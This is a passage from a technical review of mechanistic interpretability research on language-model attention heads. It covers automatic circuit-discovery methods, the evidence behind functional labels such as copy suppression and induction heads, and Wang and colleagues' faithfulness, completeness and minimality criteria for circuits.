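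They traced information between positions in the prompt, not between individual heads. To remove a connection, they took the keys and values that one position reads from another and replaced them, in every layer and head at once, with keys and values from a prompt of random words. They first kept only the connections from each example's input to its output, from these outputs to the end of the prompt, and from the new input to the end. The model kept at least 85% of its accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on capital cities and on capitalising words.

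Adding connections between examples brought all five tasks to at least 90% of full accuracy with ten examples. Bakalova and colleagues therefore describe two steps. In lower layers, the model adjusts its representation of each example using earlier ones (contextualization), and in higher layers it combines these representations at the end of the prompt (aggregation). Neither Yang and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues looked specifically for heads that connect the examples, but the symbol abstraction heads attended more sharply in the second example than in the first, which may indicate such a connection.

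Bakalova and colleagues also tested what information the second step carries. When they replaced the information from the examples with information from other valid pairs, such as different countries and their capitals, accuracy hardly changed. Mismatched pairs such as "France, London" made the model fail on four of the five tasks. In those four, the connections therefore carry the relation between input and output, independently of the particular words. In the fifth task, naming an athlete's sport, any athlete paired with any sport was enough. The model seems to use only the kinds of words involved there, so "function" is too strong a term for that information.

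On these tasks, the model doesn't seem to choose examples by their similarity to the new input. Replacing the queries or keys with those from other valid prompts had almost no effect. If the second step worked like an induction head, the model would attend most to examples that resemble the new input, so the replacement should have had a larger effect.

Connections between examples mattered most when some examples were ambiguous. Verbs such as "put" have the same present and past forms, so they fit both the past-tense rule and simple copying. With seven ambiguous examples out of ten, the full model was right 95% of the time. The version without connections between examples was right 93% of the time on ordinary prompts but only 56% on these, mostly because it copied the verb. Restoring a wider set of connections, including some through the separators, raised accuracy on the ambiguous prompts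 to 89.9%.

The team then tested which examples the connections change. Replacing the information from the ambiguous examples had little effect, even when the replacement came from a prompt with only ambiguous examples, but replacing the information from the three clear examples caused a large drop, even when the replacement came from a prompt with only clear examples. The clear examples seem to carry a stronger signal for the past tense when the model has processed them alongside ambiguous ones. Bakalova and colleagues didn't interpret the individual heads that produce this signal, so those heads have no functional labels yet.

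## Can automatic methods replace the stage-by-stage search?

In a search like Wang and colleagues', people choose the cutoffs, the inputs to test and when to stop. Automatic methods replace some of these decisions with fixed rules, and many also need much less computation.

### What the manual search costs

Path patching takes two model runs for each connection, so the number of runs rises quickly in larger models. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and the largest GPT-2 model, with 1,200 heads, has 705,000. A search tests only some of these pairs, but the number tested usually grows with the model too.

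*APP* describes an automatic version of path patching that uses two rules to decide which heads to keep at each stage. First, the size of a sender's effect must exceed the size of the average effect by more than K standard deviations (slightly more for early layers). Second, if no sender has an effect above a minimum, ε, the search adds no senders for that receiver.

With these rules, K and ε still have to be chosen. The team tried 16 combinations on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. The resulting circuits had 13 to 115 heads and reproduced 27% to 114% of the model's logit difference. The team chose the smallest circuit that reproduced at least 75%, which had 21 heads and reproduced 97%. A manual search found a 15-head circuit that reproduced 76%, and 14 of its heads were also in the automatic circuit. The two searches agree quite well here, but the team had to select the automatic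 circuit from 16 results.

### Removing connections one at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with all the connections in a model and removes those that seem unnecessary. It works backward from the output. At each component, it replaces the signal on one incoming connection at a time with the corrupted version and measures how much the model's predictions change. If the change is below a threshold, that connection stays corrupted for the rest of the search.

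Because removals are permanent, ACDC treats redundant heads differently from a search that scores each head separately. In the earlier example where B and C carry the same signal to D, separate tests miss both. ACDC removes whichever connection it tests first and keeps the other, which has become necessary. The result therefore depends partly on the order of the tests, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*.

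ACDC needs at least one model run for each connection, so it is still slow on large models. *APP* adds that ACDC's circuits can be noisy and leave out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Attribution patching, which Nanda described in 2023, estimates the effect of every patch without performing any of them:

$$\text{effect}_i \approx (\tilde{x}_i - x_i) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}$$

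Here $x_i$ is a component's output on the clean prompt, $\tilde{x}_i$ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and $L$ is the score, such as the logit difference. The gradient measures how quickly the score changes for a tiny change in the output, and the formula assumes that this rate holds for the full change. One run on each prompt and one backward pass provide all the values needed to apply the formula to every component. Syed, Rager and Conmy applied the same idea to connections later in 2023 and reported better results than with ACDC.

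The estimate is poor when effects aren't linear. If either B or C is enough on its own, a small change to one of them has almost no effect, so both gradients are close to zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that gradient estimates from the clean run miss both connections, while ACDC finds one of them.

A single score for each connection can also hide differences between positions. These differences matter for heads with several roles, such as head 11.23 in Llama-7B's box circuit. In 2025, Haklay and colleagues proposed a position-aware version of the gradient method that scores connections separately in different parts of the prompt.

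The MIB benchmark, also from 2025, compared methods for locating circuits on several tasks and models. Gradient-based methods and learned masks did best. The benchmark's scores measure how well circuits of different sizes reproduce the model's behaviour, so they don't show whether anyone can explain what the selected heads do.

### Learned gates over heads

A learned mask gives each component an adjustable weight and fits all the weights at once. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) scales each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. It keeps the model fixed and adjusts the gates so that the model predicts the right text as well as possible. The method needs no corrupted prompts, so it also works on tasks such as written mathematical reasoning, where matched pairs of prompts are hard to construct.

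A gate near 1 can mean that a head is useful or that its output makes no difference. To separate these cases, Nam and colleagues fitted the gates twice from the same starting point, once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0:

| Role | Gate when pushed towards 1 | Gate when pushed towards 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High |
| Interfering | Low | Low |
| Irrelevant | High | Low |

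The experiments used four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and each fit was repeated with ten random seeds. Across all tasks, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one of the ten fits. Only 0.7% to 1.5% of heads were facilitating in all ten on syntax questions, compared with 18% to 38% on mathematics. A head can therefore be essential in one fit and irrelevant in another, apparently because several different sets of heads can each perform the task.

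Nam and colleagues also checked whether their method agrees with the patching tests for the three-stage symbolic mechanism. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they took each head's highest facilitation score from 20 fits. The heads that patching had identified scored significantly higher than the rest. This reasonably supports the gates, although a head that is irrelevant in most fits can still get a high score in one of the 20.

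A second version of the method reveals more about what heads do by fitting the gates to preserve one form of a task and disrupt another, such as producing plurals from a written instruction or from examples. When plurals were held out of the fitting, gates meant to disrupt instructions lowered accuracy on plurals from 98% to 0% with instructions, but only from 98% to 92% with examples. Gates meant to disrupt examples lowered accuracy to 0% with examples, but also to 21% with instructions. The two forms of the task seem to depend on partly separate heads, though the second test shows this less clearly.

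### Pruning before path patching

*APP* (short for Accelerated Path Patching) keeps the backward search but first removes heads that look unimportant. It combines two pruning scores. An existing score multiplies the size of the weights by the size of the activations that they receive, and a new one uses the difference between clean and corrupted activations instead:

$$\text{score} = |W| \cdot \lVert X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{corrupted}} \rVert_2$$

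The new score tends to be higher for heads that respond to the information changed between prompts. It can miss previous-token heads, whose attention pattern is the same on both prompts, so the team kept any head selected by either score. This filter removed 56% of heads on average, and the team then ran automatic path patching only on the rest. The complete procedure needed 60% to 93% less computation than path patching on the full model.

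On the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, the faster search found 19 heads, including 18 of the 21 from the full search. Its circuit reproduced 82% of the logit difference, compared with 97% for the full search. In GPT-2 large, the faster search found only 92 of the full search's 193 heads, and its circuit reproduced 68%, compared with 93%. Much of this loss occurred because pruning removed almost half of the 193 heads before path patching began.

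The full search is an imperfect reference because its results depend strongly on K and ε. A head missing from the pruned set could be one that the full search shouldn't have included. But the lower performance in GPT-2 large suggests that pruning removed at least some useful heads.

### Heads that matter in combination

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, changed pairs of heads in GPT-2 small and found that the joint effect often differed from the sum of the separate effects. Ranking heads by their separate scores can therefore select several redundant heads and miss heads that only matter together.

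They compared top-k selection, which uses the heads' separate scores, with two methods that account for joint effects. Greedy selection repeatedly adds the head that most increases the set's joint effect. Their own method learns a mask over all heads at once. Each mask value mixes a head's ordinary attention weights with those from an altered prompt, and a penalty gradually pushes the values towards 0 or 1 until the set is small enough.

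The score measured how much the set of heads changed a model's preference between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical continuations of sentences about occupations. The table gives results for GPT-2 medium on the WinoGender dataset, with 20% of the model's 384 heads selected. The times are for each method's full run, which for greedy selection stopped at 40% of heads.

| Selection method | Score | Minutes |
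|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 random sets | 0.153 | 7.2 |
| Top-k | 0.201 | 2.8 |
| Greedy | 0.224 | 357.3 |
| Learned mask | 0.218 | 1.6 |

The learned mask recovers most of the advantage of greedy selection in a fraction of the time. Yan and colleagues describe it as better than top-k at every size and in every model, but top-k did better in Llama-3.2-1B with 10% of heads selected on the same dataset, scoring 0.450 to the mask's 0.366. The results concern sets of heads with a large combined effect on gender bias, and neither greedy selection nor the mask tests whether one selected head sends information to another.

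Chen and colleagues looked at how connections combine at a receiver. They distinguish three types, which they call gates (unrelated to the adjustable gates above). At an AND gate, the receiver needs all its inputs. At an OR gate, any one input is enough. At an ADDER gate, each input makes its own contribution. With two inputs, the result of patching one of them depends on the type:

| Gate | Corrupt one input in a clean run | Restore one input in a corrupted run |
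|---|---|---|
| AND | Large effect | Little or no effect |
| OR | Little or no effect | Large effect |
| ADDER | Partial effect | Partial effect |

Most automatic methods use only noising tests (the middle column), so they tend to miss redundant connections. Chen and colleagues run both noising and denoising tests and compare the connections each selects. They classify a connection found only by noising as AND, one found only by denoising as OR, and one found by both as ADDER. This avoids testing every combination of heads.

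The procedure was added to three methods and tested on GPT-2 small: ACDC, a gradient method and a learned mask. The combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as circuits of the same size found by noising. But removing a combined circuit did more damage than removing a noising circuit, which suggests that the combined circuit contained more of the redundant connections.

The classification depends on where the researcher sets the cutoffs. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, some ADDER connections will look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the same number from each, which is practical but arbitrary. As a separate check, they removed one or two inputs from the same receiver. Removing one input from an OR gate did little damage, while removing one from an AND gate did about as much as removing two, as the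 classification predicts.

### Scoring whole paths

The methods above score heads or single connections, so a researcher still has to work out which connections form a chain. UNPACK, the method in *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026), scores complete paths from the input tokens to the answer, using a single run of the model and no interventions. (This is a different Chen from the one who wrote the study of gates.)

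It relies on the fact that the residual stream is a sum. With the query fixed, the score that determines attention from position $i$ to position $j$ splits into one part for each component that has written at $j$:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_m q_i \cdot W_K c_{m,j}$$

Here $c_{m,j}$ is component $m$'s output at position $j$, adjusted for normalisation. UNPACK starts with each component's direct contribution to the answer's logit. It divides a head's contribution among the positions the head attends to, then among the earlier components that affected this attention, and repeats this until it reaches the input tokens. Some versions also trace contributions through queries and values. Each path gets a positive or negative score and a label for the input (query, key or value) through which it enters each head.

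On the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, UNPACK recovered three known connections between groups of heads, including which input each one uses. This is encouraging, but the team already knew which connections to look for. The scores also depend on how the method divides credit. For example, the versions that trace all three inputs weight each one by one third, although a head may depend much more on one than another. The paths it finds are therefore good candidates for path patching, which can test whether changing them alters the answer.

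### Xu's three-step filter

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, preprint, May 2026) combines a general measure of head activity with an attention screen and an ablation test.

*Ranking.* Xu records a head's output at the same point in many prompts and measures how many directions the outputs spread across:

$$PR = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

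The singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how strongly the outputs vary along each independent direction. If all outputs lie along one direction, $PR$ is 1, and if they spread evenly over 20 directions, it is 20. The final ranking adds up the spread over training, so it favours heads whose outputs stay varied:

$$I = \sum_t \max(PR_t - 1, 0)\,\Delta\log(\text{tokens}_t)$$

To screen heads, Xu then divides each head's attention to the relevant position by the attention it would give if it attended evenly to the other positions. A head with a ratio of at least 30 gets a label such as "induction". To enter the set for ablation, it needs a ratio of 50 for induction or 100 for attention to the previous token. In a text of 256 tokens with one relevant position, a ratio of 50 means the head gives that position about 20% of its attention.

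Finally, Xu ablates the selected heads by setting their outputs to zero. Xu compares the result with ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers, and with ablating every head in those layers.

Xu tested the ranking on six training runs of a small model with 128 heads, identical except for the random seed. The model learned to repeat a secret code mentioned earlier in a story. For this test, Xu ranked heads by the difference between their highest and lowest $PR$ during training rather than by the sum above. The selected heads were different in each run:

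| Seed | Heads selected |
|---|---|
| 42 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.14, 0.15 |
| 271 | 6.1, 6.10, 7.9, 7.15 |
| 149 | 6.2, 6.5, 6.6, 6.7, 7.13 |
| 256 | 5.10, 6.2, 6.4, 7.6, 7.13 |
| 123 | 5.5, 6.5, 6.11, 7.2, 7.4, 7.13 |
| 314 | 5.7, 5.14, 5.15, 7.0, 7.5 |

In the model with seed 42, ablating the four selected heads lowered accuracy from 84% to 15%, while ablating four other heads from the same layer left it at 85%. This is strong evidence that the ranking found important heads in that model.

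The result for seed 271 is less clear. Ablating the model's own selected heads lowered accuracy from 53% to 27%, but ablating the four heads selected for seed 42 lowered it to 25%. Xu concludes that both models use those four heads, which would mean that the ranking missed half of the seed 271 model's circuit. But the random control for this model used only heads from layers 6 and 7, so it doesn't rule out that removing any four heads from layer 0 would have done similar damage. The preprint's summary of all six runs nevertheless describes heads selected for other seeds as having no effect.

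The ranking was less useful in a larger model, Pythia 410M. The attention screen found 11 induction heads in that model, and ablating all of them lowered accuracy on repeated random tokens from 3.7% to 0%. Only three of the 11 were among the top 30 heads in the ranking. Xu therefore recommends screening every head in models where most heads attend mainly to the first token, which makes the ranking mostly unnecessary.

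The random control can also be unreliable. In one test on a model with 1 billion parameters, ablating a random set of heads raised accuracy from 4% to 36%. Eight other random sets gave accuracies between 0.7% and 28%. Xu recommends using at least five random sets when the effect is large or unexpected, but most of the reported controls use only one.

### From candidate heads to explanations

These methods supply candidate heads and connections, but the functional labels mostly come from elsewhere. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their gates identify which heads matter, but not why they matter or what they compute. Chen, Yang and their colleagues reported that OR gates mostly combine heads with the same function and AND gates mostly combine heads with different functions, but they took those functions from Wang and colleagues' circuit. Xu's labels describe where a head attends, and the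 screen can find only patterns that someone has already listed.

UNPACK goes further because it can give evidence that one head affects another through its queries, but it doesn't identify what information passes between them. An automatic search might have found the four S-inhibition heads, but a researcher would still have needed to suspect that they carry both a token signal and a position signal, and to write prompts that separated the two.

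## What evidence justifies a head's functional label?

A name such as "S-inhibition head" can stand for several claims, some much stronger than others. The table lists four of them, using head 8.6 from the name-completion chain as an example.

| Claim | Example: head 8.6 | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | It affects which name the model chooses | Ablation or patching, compared with matched random heads |
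| Route | It does so through the name movers' queries | Path patching into those queries |
| Content | It carries the position of the repeated name | Patching between prompts that separate this position from other information |
| General function | It steers attention away from repeated names in any text | Tests on varied text that measure how much of the head's effect the description covers |

Wang and colleagues have good evidence for the importance, route and content of the four S-inhibition heads, at least as a group. They ran these experiments only on name-completion prompts, so they didn't test the heads' general function. Even on these prompts the label is incomplete, because the path through head 8.6 sometimes raises attention to the right name instead of lowering attention to the wrong one.

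No single method supports all four claims. An attention pattern shows where a head reads on the tested prompts, but not what it writes or whether the model uses that output. The pattern can still rule out a label, since a head that never attends to the previous token isn't a previous-token head. Weights can show what a head would write if it attended to a given token, but a researcher also needs to know when it attends there. Ablation tests only a head's importance. Patching can also test content if each hypothesis predicts a different answer, as in the pointer tests on the box tasks.

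Path patching adds evidence for a route, but other routes may work equally well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports running ACDC on a copying task three times for each kind of prompt in five small models. The resulting circuits contained different connections but performed the same computation. A connection's absence from one circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

### Head 10.7 on ordinary text

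Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small has one of the best-tested labels. In 2022 it was a "negative name mover", because it attends to "Mary" and lowers the logit of "Mary". McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied the same head on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages that resembles GPT-2's training data. They concluded that its main role is *copy suppression*, which has three steps. For the text "All's fair in love and", they are:

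1. Earlier layers predict a token that already occurs in the text, here a second "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends back to the first "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", so other continuations, such as "war", become more likely.

Name completion is a special case. The name movers in layer 9 predict "Mary", so 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit.

Copy suppression also explains why, on repeated sequences of random tokens, head 10.7 lowers the logit of the token that an induction head would predict. Head 10.7 does this more strongly than any other head in the model. Olsson and colleagues had described such heads as a separate type. A researcher who started from this task would probably have called 10.7 an "anti-induction head" and might not have connected it with names.

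McDougall and colleagues first sampled from the 5% of predictions on which the head had the largest effect, which account for half of its total benefit to the model. In 80% of the sample, a single token from earlier in the text was among the model's ten strongest predictions just before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

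The weights are consistent with this description. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends only to that token, the token is among the ten whose logits fall most. To test attention, the team built a query from the direction that represents predicting a given token and compared it with the keys for every token in the vocabulary. For 95.7% of tokens, the best match was the token's own key.

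The head does seem to respond to predictions, because the match was much weaker when the query was built from the current token instead of a predicted one. Without this comparison, the result could have been a side effect of GPT-2 using the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them, with the head simply matching similar vectors.

### How much copy suppression explains

McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. At each position, they kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted would come next. From that output, they kept only the part that lowers the attended token's own logit. They replaced the rest with averages and calculated:

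$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{D_{\text{head removed}}}$$

Each $D$ is the average change in the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The result would be 100% if copy suppression were all the head did, but it was 76.9%. Restricting only the attention gave 95.2%, and restricting only the output gave 81.1%, so most of the unexplained part comes from other things the head writes.

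The 76.9% figure covers only the head's direct effect on the output, though most of the head's effect on prediction error is direct. The test is also fairly lenient about attention. It uses the head's real attention weights for the tokens it keeps, so the description doesn't have to predict them. A stricter version that also simplified the queries explained less. The team says it can't predict exactly when copy suppression happens or how strong it will be. The figure is therefore the share of the direct effect that is compatible with copy suppression, which is a weaker result than predicting that share from scratch.

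It is still much better evidence for a general function than most labels have, but it doesn't settle why the model has such a head. Wang and colleagues had speculated that negative name movers make the model less confident. McDougall and colleagues found some support for this when they removed head 10.7's direct effect and the model went from underconfident to overconfident overall.

The paper's appendix states this result in the opposite direction, but that conflicts with the paper's measurement that head 10.7 reduces overconfidence, so the direction given here is an inference. McDougall and colleagues add that the effect on confidence may be a by-product and that the head may have formed to correct naive copying by earlier layers.

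### Two mistaken names for the same head

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, repeated the search for the name-completion heads by patching each head's clean output into a corrupted run. Head 10.7 had a strong negative score, meaning that restoring its clean output moved the model away from the right name. This agrees with the 2022 result, but Munigety calls 10.7 "the backup head". In the 2022 circuit, the backup name movers are other heads, which help write the right name after the main name movers are ablated.

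McDougall and colleagues found that the two types respond to the name movers in opposite ways:

| Type | When the name movers predict a name | Effect of attending to that name |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attends to it more | Lowers its logit |
| Backup | Attends to it less | Raises its logit |

When the name movers are missing, head 10.7 has less to suppress, which makes up for part of the loss. Together with 11.10, it accounts for 39% of the compensation by later components. This is backup in one sense, but 10.7 compensates by doing less of its usual work, rather than by taking over the work of the missing heads as a backup name mover does. Munigety doesn't defend the label on these grounds and presents the result as a match with earlier research, so the label is probably a mix-up.

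*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* includes an answer by GPT-5 with a different mistake. The answer labels 10.7 a "negative name mover" but adds "subject suppressor", with the explanation that the head lowers the logit of the repeated name. That would help the model choose "Mary", but the original path patching showed that the head's direct effect works against "Mary".

### One head with several functions

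Kissane and colleagues looked for multiple functions in all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. For each head, they inspected the ten sparse autoencoder features most closely associated with it. They found that all ten features were closely related in only 14 heads, and so estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different tasks.

They checked one case without the autoencoder. The features of head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also predicts the random-looking characters at the end of some web links. They built a set of prompts for each task and ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time. Ablating 10.2 increased the prediction error most on both tasks. The same head has a third role as a backup name mover in the 2022 circuit.

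The 90% estimate is less certain than this example because it depends on people judging whether features are related, and two functions that look different may share a description. Lowering the logit of "Mary" and working against induction on random tokens looked like separate functions until copy suppression explained both. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed such patterns.

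A shared label can also hide differences between heads. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 are both induction heads, but 5.1 mainly responds when at least two tokens in a row have occurred before. In real text with such repeats, the team changed one of the two tokens so that only one still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5's was still 0.43. Usually only one token repeats in the name-completion prompts, which may be why the 2022 search found 5.5 but not 5.1.

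If heads combine several functions, smaller units may be easier to label. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement for each attention layer in two models. Each replacement learns to approximate the original layer's output. In Pythia-160M, a small model with 12 heads per layer, each replacement has about 6,000 units. Each unit writes in only one direction, and only 64 are active at any token.

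Some of these units match familiar labels, including one for copy suppression. Others are narrower, such as a unit that performs induction only for the word "you". That unit draws almost equally on two original heads, and about 25% of all units combine parts of several heads. A function can therefore use only part of a head and still be spread across more than one. However, the training method favours small, rarely active units, so they don't prove that the original model's computation is divided in the same way.

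### Labels from the weights alone

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, label heads without running any text through the model. Their method, MAPS, uses the weights to calculate which tokens a head would promote if it attended to a given token. They then compare these tokens with a list of pairs that share a relation, such as countries and their capitals:

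$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{pairs } (s,t) \text{ where } t \text{ is among the top } k \text{ tokens for } s}{\text{all pairs}}$$

For most relations, $k$ is 10, or 25 in Llama-3.1 models, which have a larger vocabulary. A head gets the label if it scores at least 15%. The same procedure with the sign reversed finds heads that suppress a relation.

The team tested 20 relations in four categories: algorithmic (a word and its first letter), knowledge (a country and its capital), linguistic (an adjective and its comparative) and translation. Many heads had labels from more than one category:

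| Model | Share of labelled heads in several categories |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 38% |
| Phi-2 | 29% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 20% |
| Pythia 12B | 20% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 11% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 11% |

These shares are lower than Kissane and colleagues' 90%, but the two studies count different things. MAPS can find only the relations on its list, and several relations from one category count once. The different values of $k$ also make it harder to compare Llama with the other models.

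Elhelo and Geva tested whether the labels predict which abilities a model loses when heads are removed. They removed up to 150 of the highest-scoring heads for a relation, then measured the model's accuracy on that relation and on others. For comparison, they also removed random heads. The table shows some of the results for Pythia 12B.

| Relation | Full model | High-scoring heads removed | Random heads removed | Other relations, before and after removing high-scoring heads |
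|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89%, 90% |
| Name copying | 100% | 24% | 100% | 90%, 92% |
| Word to first letter | 91% | 34% | 87% | 91%, 74% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92%, 63% |

For capitals and names, the labels predict the damage from removing heads very well. The heads for comparatives clearly have other functions too. The test may overstate how specialised the heads are, because the team chose comparison tasks whose labelled heads overlapped little with the removed ones.

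MAPS covers only what heads write. In GPT-2 small, it found 25 heads that copy or suppress names but had no such label in earlier work. Like copy scores, MAPS doesn't show when heads attend to names, so these heads may copy or suppress names only in other contexts.

### How cutoffs affect labels

Many labels depend on a cutoff. In the Pythia models, MAPS had 32 usable pairs of countries and capitals, so a head needs only five of them to meet the 15% cutoff for the "country to capital" label. To check that this cutoff wasn't too low, Elhelo and Geva scored matrices of random numbers with a similar spread to the real weights. In five models, none of these matrices reached the cutoff. In GPT-2 xl, five random matrices did, compared with 250 real heads.

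This is good evidence that the labels aren't just noise, but it doesn't show that 15% separates two kinds of head. Elhelo and Geva found that scores for a relation vary widely instead of forming a small group of high values, so a higher cutoff would leave fewer heads with the label even though the heads do the same thing. It would help if papers reported how many labels change when the cutoff is halved or doubled.

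### Induction heads or function-vector heads?

The choice of measure can matter more than the cutoff. Olsson and colleagues linked induction heads to in-context learning, but later researchers proposed that *function-vector heads* are responsible. These heads write a compact representation of the task shown by a prompt's examples.

To find these heads, a researcher averages a head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving a word's opposite. The researcher then shuffles the answers in a new prompt's examples, so that they no longer show the task, and replaces the head's output with the average. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer.

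Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads on each score. In seven models, the two sets had no heads in common, and in the others they overlapped by 5% to 15%. But the scores are related, since function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads.

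Ablating the heads with the highest induction scores lowered accuracy on ten-example prompts more than ablating random heads did. But in models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads lowered accuracy only about as much as ablating random heads when the top function-vector heads were spared. Ablating function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially when the top induction heads were spared.

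The comparison between function-vector heads and induction heads is somewhat biased towards function-vector heads, because their score measures an effect on the answer, while the induction score measures only attention on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this bias by using different tasks for selection and testing. Heads that score highly on both measures remain hard to classify, because ablating a head removes all of its functions at once.

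The result also depends on what "in-context learning" means. Olsson and colleagues measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank in larger models. The two papers' findings therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A head's label can also change during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that some induction heads later became function-vector heads, but they found no changes in the other direction.

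### Representing a pattern and producing the answer

A head's output can contain information that the model hardly uses. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, studied this on patterns such as AAABAAA, which continues with B. They were mainly comparing attention heads with brain recordings from people who did the same task, but they also compared two ways of selecting heads:

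- **Concept heads** produce similar outputs for the same pattern, whether it consists of English words, German words or symbols.
- **Function-vector heads** have the largest effect on the right answer when patched.

The researchers removed heads from 17 models in order of each score and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random heads. The average extra drop peaked at 42.6 percentage points for function-vector heads and 20.7 for concept heads. Concept heads therefore contribute to accuracy, but how clearly a head represents the pattern is a poor guide to how much the answer depends on that head.

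The study also includes an attention pattern without a clear function. "Novelty heads" attend mostly to the item that occurs only once. They make up 46.7% of all heads at a similarity cutoff of 0.5, but removing them did less damage than removing random heads. Pinier and colleagues say that the name describes the heads' attention pattern, not an established function.

Similarly, Munigety found that some sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 small responded strongly to one particular name, but the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly with 15 of them removed together. The features that responded most selectively also tended to have less effect on the answer.

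### Why narrower labels are still useful

A label can be useful without describing everything a head does, for example if it identifies heads whose removal stops a model from naming capitals but leaves other abilities intact. The 2022 label for head 10.7 is still accurate on name-completion prompts, where the head attends to the right name and lowers its logit. Copy suppression explains why the head does this and predicts what it does in other text. The labels "backup head" and "subject suppressor" are misleading even on the original task.

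Testing every label as thoroughly as copy suppression would also take a lot of work. McDougall and colleagues devoted most of a paper to one head and left about 23% of its direct effect unexplained. The name-completion circuit has 26 heads. Narrower labels are reasonable for most of these heads, as long as the researcher states which prompts each label covers and whether the evidence concerns the head's importance, its route or the information it carries.

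## Does a circuit that reproduces the answers explain them?

Even when every head in a circuit has a well-supported label, the circuit may not account for the behaviour. Other heads may contribute to it, or the model may have a second way to reach the same answers. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a whole circuit and applied them to their 26-head circuit for name completion.

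### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

All three criteria use the average logit difference, written as $F$. For the full model, $F(M)$ was 3.56. To calculate $F(C)$ for a circuit $C$, the team mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, and the circuit's own heads at positions where the circuit doesn't use them. This left 1.1% of the model's combinations of head and position intact, along with all the MLPs.

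*Faithfulness* requires the circuit to perform like the full model, so this gap should be small:

$$\lvert F(M) - F(C) \rvert$$

The gap was 0.46, which means that the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.

*Completeness* requires the circuit to include everything the model uses for the task. To test it, a researcher removes the same set of heads, $K$, from both the circuit and the full model. Whichever heads $K$ contains, the two should still perform alike:

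$$\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \rvert$$

Suppose a model has two identical chains, and either can produce the answer. A circuit with only the first chain is perfectly faithful. But if that chain is removed from both, the circuit can no longer answer, while the model still answers through the second chain.

The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so the team could test only a few. When they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, the gaps were small. They then used a greedy search to build sets one head at a time, and found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's logit difference. One of these sets combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Because such sets mixed heads from different classes, the team couldn't tell what the circuit was missing.

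*Minimality* requires every head in the circuit to contribute. For each head $v$, there should be some set $K$ for which removing $v$ as well makes a clear difference:

$$\lvert F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K) \rvert$$

Testing a head requires first removing a set of other heads, because they can compensate for its loss and hide its effect. With the other three S-inhibition heads already removed, removing head 8.10 lowered the circuit's logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. For every head in the circuit, the team found a set for which removing the head changed the circuit's logit difference by at least 1% of the full model's.

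This standard is lenient because researchers can choose whichever set best shows a head's effect. Backup name mover 9.0 passed by changing the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41. The formula also uses only the size of the change, so name mover 9.6 passed even though removing it after the other two name movers raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

The team also tested a smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup, negative and "fuzzy" heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. Its omissions may partly cancel out, because leaving out the negative name movers, which lower the logit difference, can mask the absence of heads that raise it. When the team removed random sets of heads or whole classes, the smaller circuit proved less complete than the full one, but the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both.

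### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the model's logit difference fell by only 5%. The eight backup name movers helped make up for the loss, though only four behave much like name movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the repeated name, and one attends mainly to the second "John". The negative name movers also became weaker, and head 10.7 began to push the output towards the right name.

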